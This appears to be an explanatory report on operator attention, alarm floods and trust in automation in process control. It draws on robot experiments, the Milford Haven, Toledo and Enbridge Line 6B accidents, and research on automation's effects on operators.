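Psychologists use two terms for this kind of absorption. Perseveration is continuing or repeating an activity after the reason for it has gone. Attentional narrowing is concentrating so heavily on one source of information that others go unseen. The two often occur together, but an operator can also perseverate without attentional narrowing, seeing and understanding a warning but carrying on anyway.

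### A robot that drove itself home

Dehais and colleagues studied both with a ground robot. Thirteen French defence staff, all experienced in operating robots, controlled it from one screen in a closed room. Most of their work depended on video from the robot's camera. Smaller areas of the screen showed a map, the mission stage, the guidance mode and the battery.

The mission lasted about four minutes. The robot drove itself to a search area and found a metal target. The participant then took over with a joystick to read a short message on each side of the target. While the participant was steering around it, an experimenter triggered a low-battery event, and the robot switched to driving itself and set off for base. It still obeyed the joystick, but whenever the participant let go, it headed for base again.

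In one experiment, 13 participants were controlling a robot when its battery ran low and it began returning to base. The battery icon turned orange above the words "Low battery", the new guidance mode flashed twice, and the mission stage changed to "Back to Base". The participants had practised this situation once during training and knew that they should let the robot return. Nine of them kept steering it back to the target. They said afterwards that the robot's behaviour had surprised them and that they had noticed none of the changes on the screen, although they had 50 seconds to do so. The other four soon noticed the battery warning and let the robot return.

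| During the battery failure | Nine who kept steering | Four who let go |
|---|---|---|
| Heart rate above resting level | 16.8 beats a minute | 3.2 beats a minute |
| Share of gaze time on the video | 95% | 82% |
| Areas of the screen looked at | 3.1 | 7.8 |
| People who looked at the battery display | 0 | 4 |

This was an action conflict, because the participant and the robot were steering toward different places. The nine participants never noticed the underlying observation conflict about the battery.

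Dehais and colleagues conclude that the conflict led to perseveration and narrowed people's attention. The experiment is too small to settle this, and they acknowledge that testing only thirteen people with one kind of failure limits what they can claim. They ran statistical tests only on the group of nine because the other four were too few, so the differences in the table are descriptive.

The order of events also makes the cause harder to establish. The failure always came last, straight after a task that required people to stare at the video, and nobody did the mission without a failure. The four who let go had already been looking at more of the screen before the failure. Fixation may therefore be partly a cause of the conflict, since someone already fixed on the video could miss the orange icon and end up fighting the robot. The researchers' interpretation is supported by the nine people's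 heart rates, which rose once the failure began, and by their gaze, which narrowed further even though the target was no harder to read.

"Perseveration" may also be a little unfair to the nine. They did not know the battery was low, and it is sensible to steer a misbehaving robot back to its target.

A process plant differs from this set-up in that its alarms usually make a sound, a shift lasts twelve hours, not the experiment's four minutes, and a colleague may be sitting at the next console. The experiment shows that trained people can miss a plain visual warning while they struggle with an automatic system, but we can't use it to estimate how often board operators do.

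### Taking the picture away

If people miss warnings because they cannot look away from something else, adding another warning may not help. In *Mitigation of Conflicts with Automation*, Dehais, Causse and Tremblay (2011) tried removing what people were looking at. They used the same robot and mission, and randomly assigned 23 participants to two groups. When the battery failed, one group's video disappeared for one second. An explanation of the robot's behaviour then replaced it for three seconds and stayed on top of the returning video for three more. The robot stood still during this time.

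Ten of the 11 people in the treated group let the robot go home, compared with four of the 12 in the control group. If the treatment had made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large about once in a hundred times. The eleventh person in the treated group understood the warning but thought the battery would last. After the failure, the treated group spent 60% of its gaze time on the video, compared with 91% for the control group.

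The remedy worked, but it combined a blank picture, a clear message in the middle of the screen and a stationary robot. No group got the message without the blanking, so the message alone might have worked as well. The treatment also began at the same moment as the failure, before any struggle had started, so it may have prevented fixation without being able to break it once it had set in.

The two papers probably share most of their participants. Both report four people who let go without help. The average ages fit if the thirteen are the twelve controls plus one 23-year-old, and the number of screen areas people looked at fits too. The two sets of fighting operators are therefore probably not independent evidence.

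Dehais and colleagues would use such blanking only as a last resort, because removing information can be dangerous. In a control room, the software would also have to detect that the operator was wrong and which screen was holding their attention. At the two refineries described below, no part of the control system had identified the problem.

### Milford Haven, 1994

On 24 July 1994, lightning disrupted the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. In a unit that kept running, an outlet valve was shut although the control system showed it as open. The operators had no reason to doubt the display, so this was a case of false agreement. Liquid built up behind the valve and overflowed into the pipes leading to the flare. About five hours after the storm, a corroded flare pipe broke. About 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded, injuring 26 people.

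Two operators faced 275 alarms in the last 10.7 minutes before the explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* lists the excessive number of alarms among the failings because it made the operators' response less effective. The control panel had no graphics that gave an overview of the process, so the operators had to work out what was happening from little besides the alarms.

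### Toledo, 2022

On 20 September 2022, a fire at the BP-Husky refinery near Toledo, Ohio, killed two brothers, one an outside operator and the other an operator trainee. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024) counts 3,712 alarms at one operator's console between 6:50 a.m. and 6:49 p.m.

The day began with a leak of naphtha, a light, flammable liquid distilled from crude oil. Staff shut down the unit that normally processed the naphtha and bypassed another, the coker gas plant. The main crude oil tower kept running with only one outlet for its naphtha, and its pressure rose too high eleven times during the day shift. In the afternoon, managers and engineers discussed shutting the tower down or circulating its oil without fresh feed, but decided against both. One of them wrote an email summarising the meeting but never sent it.

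At 4:56 p.m., soon after the night shift arrived, a board operator cut off the light crude oil, about a third of the tower's feed, to make less naphtha. The sudden change upset the tower. The drum that collected its naphtha went from 47% full to 89% within five minutes. If the drum overflowed, liquid would reach a compressor and shut down another unit, so at 5:41 a board operator opened a valve to store some of the naphtha in the bypassed gas plant.

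The tower there filled in about 14 minutes. Naphtha ran back from it through the open bypass into a drum that normally held only fuel gas for the furnaces.

| Time | Alarm or reading | What the board operators did |
|---|---|---|
| After 5:41 | Two high-level alarms on the gas plant's tower | Shelved both, which hid them for a time |
| 6:10 | High level in the fuel gas drum | Radioed the outside operators about seven minutes later |
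| 6:30 | High flow from the gas plant to the fuel gas drum, 22 times in a minute | Nothing that investigators could find |
| 6:39 | Flammable gas near the drum, shown as a number but with the control-room alarm disabled | Nothing that investigators could find |

The outside operators found liquid above the top of the drum's sight glass, and the board operator told them to drain it as fast as they could. Workers there believed it was a watery solution, and nobody outside knew about the valve. After the other drains failed to empty the drum, the two brothers removed a flange and let the liquid out onto the ground. It formed a vapour cloud, which caught fire at 6:46. A board operator realised where the naphtha was coming from and closed the valve at 7:04.

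One of the drum's level instruments made things worse. It was calibrated for a heavier liquid, so it stuck at about 67% when the drum was already full, then fell to zero when someone opened a small drain on it. A second instrument and the sight glass showed the drum was full. This was an observation conflict, but the density error and the open drain made the wrong reading look plausible.

The CSB concludes that the flood of alarms overwhelmed the board operators and that they might have closed the valve in time if there had been fewer. This is uncertain because, even with fewer alarms, they would still have had to work out an unfamiliar route for the naphtha. The night shift had no procedure for liquid in the fuel gas drum and did not know that the day shift had closed the outlet at the bottom of the gas plant's tower. The same overflow had happened in 2019, but the refinery had not properly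 explained it to its operators. However, the most frequent alarm of the last 75 minutes named the pipe the naphtha was flowing through.

The evidence for buried warnings at Toledo is strong, but the only evidence for fixation is that people carried on, which is weak grounds for calling it perseveration. One board operator did think of the upset as normal and believed that the crew could handle it, and HSE lists similar attempts to keep a unit running among the failings at Milford Haven. But nobody recorded where the Toledo operators were looking. They were not working against a controller either, and one of them remembered that by then "almost everything's in manual". The decision to keep the tower running came from a meeting, where people had time to think.

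### Seconds per alarm

The usual benchmarks for alarm systems come from three documents. EEMUA 191 is a guide from an association of companies that own and run industrial plants. ISA-18.2 is a standard from the International Society of Automation, and IEC 62682 is an international standard that grew out of it and uses much the same figures. More than ten alarms in ten minutes generally counts as an alarm flood. Dividing the time by the number of alarms puts the two accidents on the same scale:

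| Benchmark or event | Alarms | Time | Seconds per alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flood threshold (ISA-18.2, IEC 62682) | 10 | 10 min | 60 |
| "Hard to cope with" after an upset (EEMUA 191) | 20 to 100 | 10 min | 30 to 6 |
| "Definitely excessive" (EEMUA 191) | Over 100 | 10 min | Under 6 |
| Toledo, whole day | 3,712 | 12 h | 11.6 |
| Toledo, 5:30 to 6:45 p.m. | 765 | 75 min | 5.9 |
| Toledo, worst ten minutes | 281 | 10 min | 2.1 |
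| Milford Haven, before the explosion | 275 | 10.7 min | 2.3 |

Responding to the 281 alarms at Toledo would have taken one person more than an hour and a half at 20 seconds each, a typical control-room response time.

These averages overstate the load somewhat, because many of the alarms were repeats. The 765 alarms in the last 75 minutes came from only 203 sources, and six sources produced nearly half of the alarms. If each source had sounded once, the operators would have had about 22 seconds per alarm, which is almost four times as long but still "hard to cope with" on EEMUA's scale.

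ISA-18.2 recommends that an alarm system spend less than about 1% of its time in flood, measured over at least 30 days. One per cent of a month is about seven hours, so a plant can meet this target even if one operator spends most of a shift in a flood. Toledo's monthly figures gave little warning, with the console in flood for 0.3% of the time or less in January and February 2022.

CSB recommended that the International Society of Automation add targets for single floods, such as a peak rate. The refinery's new owner has since added the EEMUA guidance to its alarm policy. It now analyses floods daily as well as monthly, and reviews each time a console exceeds a set number of alarms in ten minutes. CSB closed its recommendation to the refinery on the basis of these changes.

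### Removing alarms without losing the one that matters

Engineers usually begin with rationalisation, in which they review every alarm and ask what the operator should do when it sounds. If no action is needed, they remove the alarm. They give each remaining alarm a priority, a limit and a written response. This is slow, but it is the safest way to cut the number of alarms because people can discuss each case in advance.

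Two other methods, deadbands and time delays, reduce repeated alarms. If the high-level alarm on a separator is set at 70% and the liquid sloshes between 69% and 71%, the alarm will sound with every wave. With a deadband of three points, it sounds once and does not reset until the level falls below 67%. A time delay has a similar effect, since the alarm sounds only if the level stays high for, say, ten seconds. CSB thinks that fuller use of these two methods would have made the Toledo alarm flood more manageable.

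Suppression hides an alarm while its condition is still present. An operator can do this by hand, which is called shelving, or software can do it by rule, for example by hiding the low-flow alarms of a pump that is switched off. Grouping replaces several related alarms with one. When a compressor trips, the operator might see "compressor tripped" instead of thirty alarms caused by the trip.

Each of these methods involves judging which alarms don't matter, and that judgement can be wrong, as it was at Toledo. The operator who shelved the two tower alarms had reason to think they added nothing, since the crew was filling that part of the plant on purpose. But those alarms marked the point at which the naphtha was about to flow out of that part of the plant.

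Software could have made the same mistake. Because the gas plant was bypassed, a rule that hid alarms from out-of-service equipment might well have hidden these two. A rule that silenced the most frequent alarm would have removed the best clue to the liquid's source. A deadband or delay would have been safer, because it reduces repeats but keeps the alarm on the list.

Grouping alarms has a similar weakness. If a group alarm is already active because of a minor fault, a serious fault in the same group may add nothing to the screen. The software needs to sound the group alarm again when another alarm in the group goes off, though this adds noise.

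The refinery's 2023 alarm policy allows automatic suppression only where it cannot lead to a hazardous situation. This rule is sensible but works only if the engineers foresee the situation. Alarms can also disappear by accident. A configuration error had disabled the control-room alarm for gas near the drum, although the horn beside the drum was audible in the background of a radio call.

Some alarms should not depend on an operator's attention. An early design for the gas plant included an interlock that would have automatically closed the naphtha valve when the tower level was high, but the team reviewing the design in 2016 appears to have removed it as unnecessary. The interlock would have caused an action conflict over the closing valve at about 5:55 p.m., which the board operators might have found infuriating, but without it they had two more alarms instead.

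### Spotting an overloaded operator

If operators under pressure behave in recognisable ways, monitoring in the control room could detect when one of them is about to miss something. The robot experiments used eye trackers and heart monitors for this, but few operators would want to wear them for a whole shift. Heart rate is also a poor real-time indicator because it varies between people and rises with emotion.

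*Managing the unexpected*, the 2025 study of alarm responses, tested whether process data and operators' logged actions could predict a correct response to abnormal situations on a simulated formaldehyde plant. Some of these measures were predictive. That is promising, since a control system can record such data anyway, without interrupting anyone.

Toledo's records contain actions of this kind, such as the two shelved alarms and the seven minutes before the radio call. In hindsight they look like signs of trouble, but operators also shelve alarms on ordinary days, and a useful system would have to distinguish the two cases. The simulated upsets used to train a model may not include anything like twelve hours of cascading failures. The model also predicts only that the operator will respond badly, not what the right response would be. Its warning would be more useful on a supervisor's screen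 than on the operator's, where it would be one more alarm.

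## Trust, over-reliance and dismissed warnings

An operator can also understand a warning and decide that it is false. That decision depends partly on how much they trust the system that issued the warning and partly on how often that system has been wrong.

### Trust and what people do with it

Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance, by contrast, is a behaviour, such as leaving a controller in automatic. An operator who trusts a controller may still move the valve by hand because switching to automatic would take too long, and one who distrusts it may leave it in automatic because three units need attention at once.

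In *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, Patton (2023) follows an earlier distinction between two responses to alarm systems. Compliance is accepting an alarm when it sounds, and reliance, in a narrower sense, is accepting that all is well while the alarm is silent. False alarms reduce compliance, while missed events reduce reliance. If a leak detector catches every leak but often gives false alarms, operators can therefore come to trust its silence but dismiss its alarms.

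Parasuraman and Riley, in *Humans and Automation* (1997), distinguish misuse, which is over-reliance on automation, from disuse, which is rejecting automation that would have helped. Lee and See give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the benefit.

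Automation bias is a form of misuse in which people accept automated advice, or miss what the automation fails to report, without checking adequately. The Texas City operator who took an alarm's silence as a sign that the level was falling did something similar, but had almost nothing to check it against.

### Why more trust is not the goal

Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable a system is in the situation at hand. Lee and See use "overtrust" for trust that exceeds this reliability and "distrust" for trust that falls short of it. They add that trust should change when the automation's capability changes, and that people should be able to trust one function or mode more than another.

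Suppose a leak detection program is right 99% of the time in steady flow but only 60% of the time during start-up. An operator who trusts it moderately in both conditions will trust it too little in steady flow and too much during start-up. Persuading the operator to trust the program more would fix the first problem but worsen the second.

More trust helps in some cases. Patton notes that human-automation teams are often less accurate than the automation alone, because people overrule correct advice. But this is a reason to trust a reliable system, and an operator still has to know when the system is reliable.

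### Experiments on a simulated milk plant

Much of what researchers know about trust in process control comes from a computer-simulated milk pasteurisation plant. Raw milk flows from a vat through a pump and a heater. Milk that leaves the heater at 70 to 85°C counts as pasteurised, hotter milk goes to waste, and cooler milk returns to the vat. The operator tries to pasteurise as much milk as possible and can set the pump by hand or leave it on automatic.

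Muir and Moray (1996) gave the pump two kinds of fault. It could deliver a different flow from the one requested, or its display could show a different flow from the real one. Either error could be constant or random. Trust depended mainly on how competent the pump seemed, and any sign of incompetence reduced trust, even when the plant performed just as well.

Jieun Lee (2020), in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, rebuilt the plant and repeated the experiment with 12 male students, more than in the original. Three of them let the vat level get out of hand and crashed the plant, which left nine for the analysis. After at least eight training sessions, each student ran nine versions of the plant, covering every combination of pump and display fault. The constant errors were 10%. Averaged over the pump faults, the results were:

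| Pump display | Overall trust (out of 100) | Time in automatic |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 83 | 65% |
| Always 10% too high | 79 | 63% |
| Random error | 75 | 63% |

Faults in the pump itself had no significant effect on trust. The eight-point drop in trust when the display was randomly wrong is only weak evidence that display faults matter more. The thesis reports a p-value of 0.04 for this drop and describes it as corrected for multiple comparisons, but 0.04 is the uncorrected value. Correcting for three comparisons would raise it to about 0.13.

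Use of the automatic mode, shown in the last column, hardly changed. Individual students' use varied almost as much as an average of 64% allows, so most of them must have used automatic nearly all the time or almost never. Habit or preference seems to have mattered more than a difference of a few points in trust.

Lee and Moray tracked trust as faults came and went. According to Jieun Lee's summary, trust was lowest when a fault first appeared, then partly recovered even while the fault continued. One plausible reason is that operators can learn to work around a constant fault, for example by requesting less from a pump that always delivers 10% too much. Some later driving experiments found that trust recovered fully after a period without faults.

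John Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, reports four experiments on such a plant and adds the operators' confidence in their own manual control. In simplified form, the model is

$$U_t = \phi\,U_{t-1} + a\,(T_t - S_t) + b$$

Here $U_t$ is how much the operator uses the automatic controller on this run, $U_{t-1}$ is how much they used it on the last run, $T_t$ is trust and $S_t$ is self-confidence. The operator's personal leaning towards automatic or manual is $b$, and $\phi$ and $a$ are weights. Suppose an operator rates trust at 7 and self-confidence at 5, and so leaves the pump in automatic. If a fault cuts trust to 4, trust minus self-confidence becomes negative and the operator tends to switch to manual. An operator with the same trust ratings but a self-confidence of 2 would tend to stay in automatic even after the fault.

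The full model accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation in the use of three automatic controllers, and a further experiment with different faults supported it. That is a close fit for a model of human behaviour, but trust does not explain all of it. Some of the fit comes from the operators' personal leanings, which matched their general attitudes to automation, and some probably comes from operators continuing to do what they were already doing.

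Patton's recent experiments, on managing a warehouse and detecting hostile ships, also linked higher trust and lower self-confidence to more use of automation. An operator who never practises manual control may therefore leave a plant in automatic even without much trust in the automation.

In John Lee's fourth experiment, operators more often checked the controllers they distrusted. Some distrust is therefore useful, provided it leads operators to check the automation more closely rather than ignore it.

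### One real alarm in a hundred

False alarms can lead people, with good reason, to ignore warnings. Suppose a pipeline leaks on 1 shift in 10,000, and its leak detection system sounds an alarm on 95% of shifts with a leak and 1% of shifts without one.

In a million shifts there will be 100 with a leak, and the system will catch 95 of them. It will also sound on 1% of the other 999,900 shifts, which makes 9,999 false alarms. The chance that a given alarm is real is therefore

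$$P(\text{leak} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{95}{95 + 9{,}999} \approx 0.0094$$

or about 0.9%. The detector is good, but leaks are so rare that even a small rate of false alarms swamps the real ones. Richard Kuprewicz, a pipeline safety expert, gave a similar figure in Inside Climate News' *Enbridge Restarted Ruptured Oil Pipeline —Twice*, saying that leak alarms are false 99 times out of 100. That was a rough estimate, but it suggests that the example is not far-fetched.

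With two shifts a day, operators would get a false alarm about every 50 days and a real one about every 14 years. An operator could dismiss every alarm for a decade and never be wrong, and each correct dismissal would strengthen a habit that would then lead them to dismiss the real one.

At each alarm, an operator can reasonably believe that there is probably no leak, but whether it is reasonable to keep pumping depends on the costs. If an ignored leak costs $767 million, a 0.94% chance of one has an expected cost of about $7 million. Stopping the pipeline to check would be worthwhile if it cost less than that and prevented the whole loss, even though the check would find nothing about 99 times in 100.

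A second sign can greatly change the odds of a leak, but only if it does not share a cause with the false alarms. Suppose pressure stays low on 90% of the shifts with a leak. The less often it also stays low when the alarm is false, the stronger the evidence of a leak.

| Evidence | Low pressure when the alarm is false | Chance of a leak |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm alone | | 0.9% |
| Alarm and low pressure, unrelated causes | 1% | 46% |
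| Alarm and low pressure, often the same harmless cause | 50% | 1.7% |

If the harmless causes of the alarm and the low pressure are unrelated, the low pressure multiplies the odds of a leak by 90 (90% divided by 1%). If some harmless condition often produces both, the low pressure multiplies the odds by only 1.8. Operators who think they know of such a condition will stay calm when they see the low pressure, as the operators at Enbridge did.

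### The Line 6B spill

The Line 6B pipeline carried crude oil 293 miles from Griffith, Indiana, to Sarnia, Ontario. The Canadian company Enbridge operated it from a control room in Edmonton, Alberta. On 25 July 2010 the line ruptured near Marshall, Michigan, and the control room staff did not find out for more than 17 hours. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed those hours from control-system data, transcripts and interviews in *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012).

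Enbridge's leak detection software, the Material Balance System, used live pressures, flows and temperatures to calculate what the meters along the line should read. It raised an alarm when too much oil was missing. An analyst in the control room then examined the alarm, because the operators were not trained to use the software.

Column separation can also make oil seem to be missing. If the pressure in part of a pipeline falls too low, some of the oil turns to vapour and leaves a gap in the column of liquid. When pumping resumes, oil has to fill the gap before it comes out at the far end. Until then, the operator sees oil going in, little coming out and low pressure in between, as they would with a leak.

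| Time | Event | Response in the control room |
|---|---|---|
| 5:58 p.m. | The pipe ruptures during a planned shutdown, and pressure alarms and a severe leak alarm follow | The analyst blames column separation |
| 8:00 to 8:30 p.m. | The night shift takes over | The new operator hears about the planned start-up but not the alarms |
| 4:04 to 5:03 a.m. | First restart, with repeated leak alarms | Staff keep pumping to close the supposed gap |
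| 7:20 to 7:52 a.m. | Second restart, with more leak alarms | Staff still blame column separation |
| 10:16 a.m. | A shift lead asks whether to send someone to walk the line | A regional manager thinks not and accepts a third start |
| 11:17 a.m. | A gas utility worker phones to report oil in a creek | Staff close the valves on either side |

About 843,000 gallons of oil escaped, 81% of it during the two restarts. About 320 people reported symptoms consistent with exposure to crude oil, and by 2012 the costs had passed $767 million.

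The first leak alarm cleared within minutes because the shutdown had stopped the flow, leaving no imbalance for the software to detect. Both operators at the console told investigators that this ended their concern about the low pressure. The screen no longer showed the interpretation conflict between them and the software, but nobody had resolved it.

Enbridge required staff to exchange certain information at shift change but not to write it down. The night operator said he did not hear about the alarms, and one of the two night shift leads said he did not even hear about the shutdown. So when the leak alarms returned at 4:12 a.m., they looked like a start-up problem. That morning, the third-shift operator looked up the evening's pressure record, which showed a sudden large drop at Marshall, and took it straight to a shift lead. This led to the question about walking the line.

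During the first restart, oil was entering the line at about 396,000 gallons an hour, and after nearly an hour Sarnia had received only 71,062 gallons. One Enbridge procedure required staff to treat a difference of more than 10% between the oil entering the line and the oil received as a confirmed leak. But a large enough gap in the column of oil could also explain the shortfall, and staff thought enough oil had drained out of the line during the shutdown to leave such a gap.

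The land around Marshall is nearly flat, which makes column separation less likely there. Neither analyst's diagnosis led the operators to check the elevation profile, and they also did not check how often such alarms occurred on this line. Across the control room, analysts received between 1.6 and 4.2 calls per shift about leak alarms, and one analyst attributed three out of five to column separation. Line 6B had produced only three such alarms in the past year, none of them near Marshall. With three false alarms in about 730 shifts, and the other figures from the example above, the chance that an alarm is real rises from 0.9% to about 2%. That is still too low for the rarity of the alarms alone to have convinced anyone, but it should have led the operators to look for a sign that column separation could not explain.

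Residents had been calling the emergency number about a strong smell of gas or oil since 9:25 p.m. Their reports were evidence independent of the control room's software and pressure readings. But firefighters looked for natural gas, found none and did not call Enbridge. At 10:16 a.m. the regional manager took the lack of calls to the company as a reason to doubt a rupture.

### The analyst's "false" alarm

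The analyst's job was to judge whether the software was working properly. Under Enbridge's flowchart, if the software showed column separation, the analyst was to tell the shift lead that the software was unreliable and that the operator should decide whether to start the line. "Unreliable" here means that the software cannot be used to determine whether there is a leak.

Control room staff expected the analyst to give a simpler answer for each alarm, "valid" or "false", though neither word appeared in the flowchart. When the night shift lead asked, the analyst said "false", which implied that there was no leak when the software could not tell. Under the control room's procedures, a false alarm allowed a restart without higher approval.

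The flowchart was also misleading, because a large enough leak could produce the same evidence that staff used to dismiss the leak alarm. A rupture empties part of the pipe, and the software displays the resulting gap as column separation. A display of column separation was therefore almost no help in judging whether there was a leak.

A time limit should have stopped the pumping anyway. In 1991 another Enbridge pipeline had ruptured at Grand Rapids, Minnesota, and spilled 1.7 million gallons. Staff in the Edmonton control room had blamed column separation and faulty instruments and kept pumping for more than an hour. Enbridge then introduced a ten-minute limit on running a line with an unexplained or unresolved problem. The rule suited rare leaks because it did not depend on anyone getting the diagnosis right.

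On the night of the Marshall spill, a shift lead used an unapproved draft procedure instead. Under the draft, the ten-minute limit began only after the time needed to fill the gap, which the shift lead estimated at 20 minutes. The first restart lasted 59 minutes, longer than even the draft allowed. One operator told investigators that staff had become used to exceeding the limit. The Canadian regulator, the National Energy Board, also wrote that Enbridge had not followed approved procedures.

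### Distrust, a wrong mental model or the team?

The staff called a correct alarm false, so distrust of automation is part of the explanation. However, they rejected the software's leak alarm but accepted what it showed about column separation, although both came from the same program and the same readings. In Patton's terms, this was a failure of compliance. The staff's distrust had some basis, because the software was less reliable during start-up.

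A wrong mental model explains more. The staff believed that column separation and a leak were alternatives, but a leak can cause the same signs as column separation. They also lacked practice in telling the two apart, because few had experienced a rupture and the training simulator did not include Material Balance System alarms. The 1991 spill is strong evidence for this explanation, because a different crew had made almost the same mistake with the same kind of signs.

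However, a purely individual explanation cannot account for what happened, because people did think of a leak in time. During the first restart, the night operator told a colleague in Sarnia that either the line had drained or it was leaking. After the second, he said, "Something about this feels wrong." The Sarnia operator told investigators that he had raised the possibility of a leak with both shift leads and the analyst, and that the analyst had dismissed it.

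The NTSB gives most weight to how the team worked together. It concludes that the analyst became the leader in practice, that nobody challenged the cause and remedy the analyst offered, and that the on-call supervisor deferred to the analyst, who had no formal authority over the line. The night operator had 3.5 years of experience, while the analyst had spent 20 years as an operator before becoming an analyst. The evidence points to deference rather than team pressure, and operators could stop the flow without fear of punishment.

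The best explanation seems to be that the staff shared a wrong model and that deference kept them from correcting it. They trusted a person's account of the software more than the software's alarm. Trust between people may also work a little differently from trust in machines. *The dynamics of trust* compared the two in simulated process control and found that trust predicted how people divided tasks in both cases, but more weakly when the partner was human. An operator may hand a decision to a colleague for reasons that have little to do with trust, such as rank or politeness.

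### Do explanations help people trust wisely?

If operators dismiss warnings they do not understand, an obvious remedy is for the software to give the reasons for each warning. A leak alarm alone gives an operator no reasoning to check. A message that read "column separation likely near Marshall, maximum rise in terrain 100 feet" would have given the Enbridge staff a reason to doubt their diagnosis. The Mars-landing experiments by Srivastava and colleagues partly support this, since people who saw the background information first were better at recognising wrong advice.

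But an explanation can also make a wrong answer more convincing. The analysts at Enbridge gave the staff a cause that accounted for the alarm, the low pressure and the missing oil, and the staff stopped looking for another. If the analysts had only called it a false alarm, somebody might have asked where the oil had gone.

Jieun Lee found a hint of the same problem in a later version of the milk-plant experiment. When participants felt that they understood how the plant's subsystems worked, faith was the best predictor of their trust. Faith here means expecting the machine to cope with future situations that its past behaviour gives no evidence about. This was a correlation among engineering students, and it concerns their feeling of understanding rather than their actual understanding. People also respond to how advice is worded, even though the wording doesn't make it more accurate. Lee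 and See describe research in which dominant people preferred a computer that told them they should "definitely" do something, while submissive people preferred one that said "perhaps".

None of these studies tested an AI adviser's explanations on working plant operators, but they suggest what such a test should measure. Suppose an adviser is correct 900 times in 1,000, and explanations raise acceptance of its correct advice from 80% to 90% and of its incorrect advice from 50% to 70%.

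| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 720 | 810 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 50 | 30 |
| Correct decisions | 770 | 840 |
| Wrong advice accepted | 50 | 70 |

The operator now makes more correct decisions, so a study that counted only those would report an improvement. But the operator also accepts 40% more of the wrong advice. The trade-off may be worthwhile if most decisions are small setpoint adjustments, but not if one of the 20 extra mistakes is restarting a ruptured pipeline.

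## Who should have the last word when operator and system disagree

Enbridge's leak detection software could sound an alarm but could not stop the pumps. The staff had the last word, and they used it to keep pumping oil into a ruptured pipe. Even so, most plants let operators overrule their controllers and advisory software. The argument for this has three premises:

1. Operators can detect the automation's errors.
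2. Operators can act better than the automation in the time available.
3. Operators are accountable for what happens.

According to this argument, operators should have the final say if all three claims are true. But an operator who can overrule the automation when it is wrong can also overrule it when it is right, as the Three Mile Island operators did when they cut back the emergency injection. The conclusion therefore follows only if the good overrides also outweigh the bad ones, which depends on how often each happens and how serious the consequences are.

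### What automation does to the people who supervise it

Operators sometimes catch the automation's errors, often because they have evidence that it lacks, such as a sight glass or the sound of a pump. ARIA (2015), a synthesis of French accidents, says operators have detected dangers "beyond the likely detection possibilities of any current or future controller". A record of past accidents cannot support a claim about all future controllers, or show how often operators succeed today.

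Bainbridge gave the classic argument against counting on operators in this way. Designers who think operators are unreliable automate as much of their work as possible. But designers also make mistakes, which can be a major source of trouble in operation, and they leave operators the tasks nobody knows how to automate, including handling abnormal conditions. Operators therefore get the hardest cases, while automation takes away the easier work that would have prepared them.

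Manual skill is the first skill operators lose without practice. An experienced operator changes a flow by hand in a few moves, and the process settles smoothly at its new value. A beginner overshoots and corrects, so the process swings around the target. Someone who has watched a controller for years may perform like a beginner when they take over. If the process then starts to swing, they can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or they have misjudged the valve.

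Operators' knowledge of the plant also fades, because people remember best what they use often. They acquire this knowledge by acting and seeing the result, which classroom teaching cannot replace. In 1983, Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. Most of those operators must have retired by now. ABB's *The Control Room Levels Up* describes oil and gas operators who have less opportunity to learn their processes closely, so companies now have to build this knowledge deliberately. ABB sells control systems and has an interest in the remedy, but the observation fits Bainbridge's prediction.

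An operator who takes over in a hurry lacks a picture of the plant's current state, because building one takes time. By then something is usually wrong with the process, so the operator needs more skill and a lighter workload than usual, but is likely to have neither.

Operators are poorly suited to watching the automation and calling for help when something goes wrong. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on a source where very little happened for more than about half an hour. An alarm can monitor the plant instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Requiring operators to log the readings doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. If a computer weighs more variables than a person can, and does it faster, nobody can check its decisions as it makes them.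 The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable, although the company may have bought the computer because human judgement was not good enough.

The half-hour limit applies better to a quiet night shift than to a busy control room. Bainbridge accepts that operators who deal with frequent alarms get plenty of practice, and concludes that the most successful automation, which rarely needs intervention, may need the most investment in operator training. Simulators help, but nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so the training has to cover general strategies. Bainbridge also suggests letting operators run the process by hand for a short time each shift. At one automated plant, managers had to be present at night to stop operators from switching it to manual. Switching may have been poor discipline, but it would also have kept the operators in practice.

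### Do people fall harder from higher automation?

Bainbridge relied mostly on reasoning, and later researchers tried to measure the effect. They rank systems by degree of automation, which rises as software does more of a task or takes on later steps in it. These steps run from collecting and analysing information to choosing an action and carrying it out. A higher degree of automation should improve routine performance but make people perform worse when the automation fails. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, compare this to felling trees, where taller trees fall harder.

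Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues tested the prediction in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. For each experiment, they calculated a rank correlation between the degree of automation and the outcome. The correlation runs from −1 to +1, and a positive value means the outcome rose with more automation.

| Outcome | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|
| Routine performance | +0.51 |
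| Performance after the automation broke down | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rated it | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | −0.29 |

All four results are in the predicted direction, though the workload result was not quite statistically significant. The method does not account for effect size, so a small but significant difference counts as much as a large one.

The harm looked greatest where software went from analysing information to choosing the action. In experiments that covered this shift, the correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90. However, only two of the six experiments in that comparison measured performance after a breakdown, and two of the meta-analysis's authors had worked on both.

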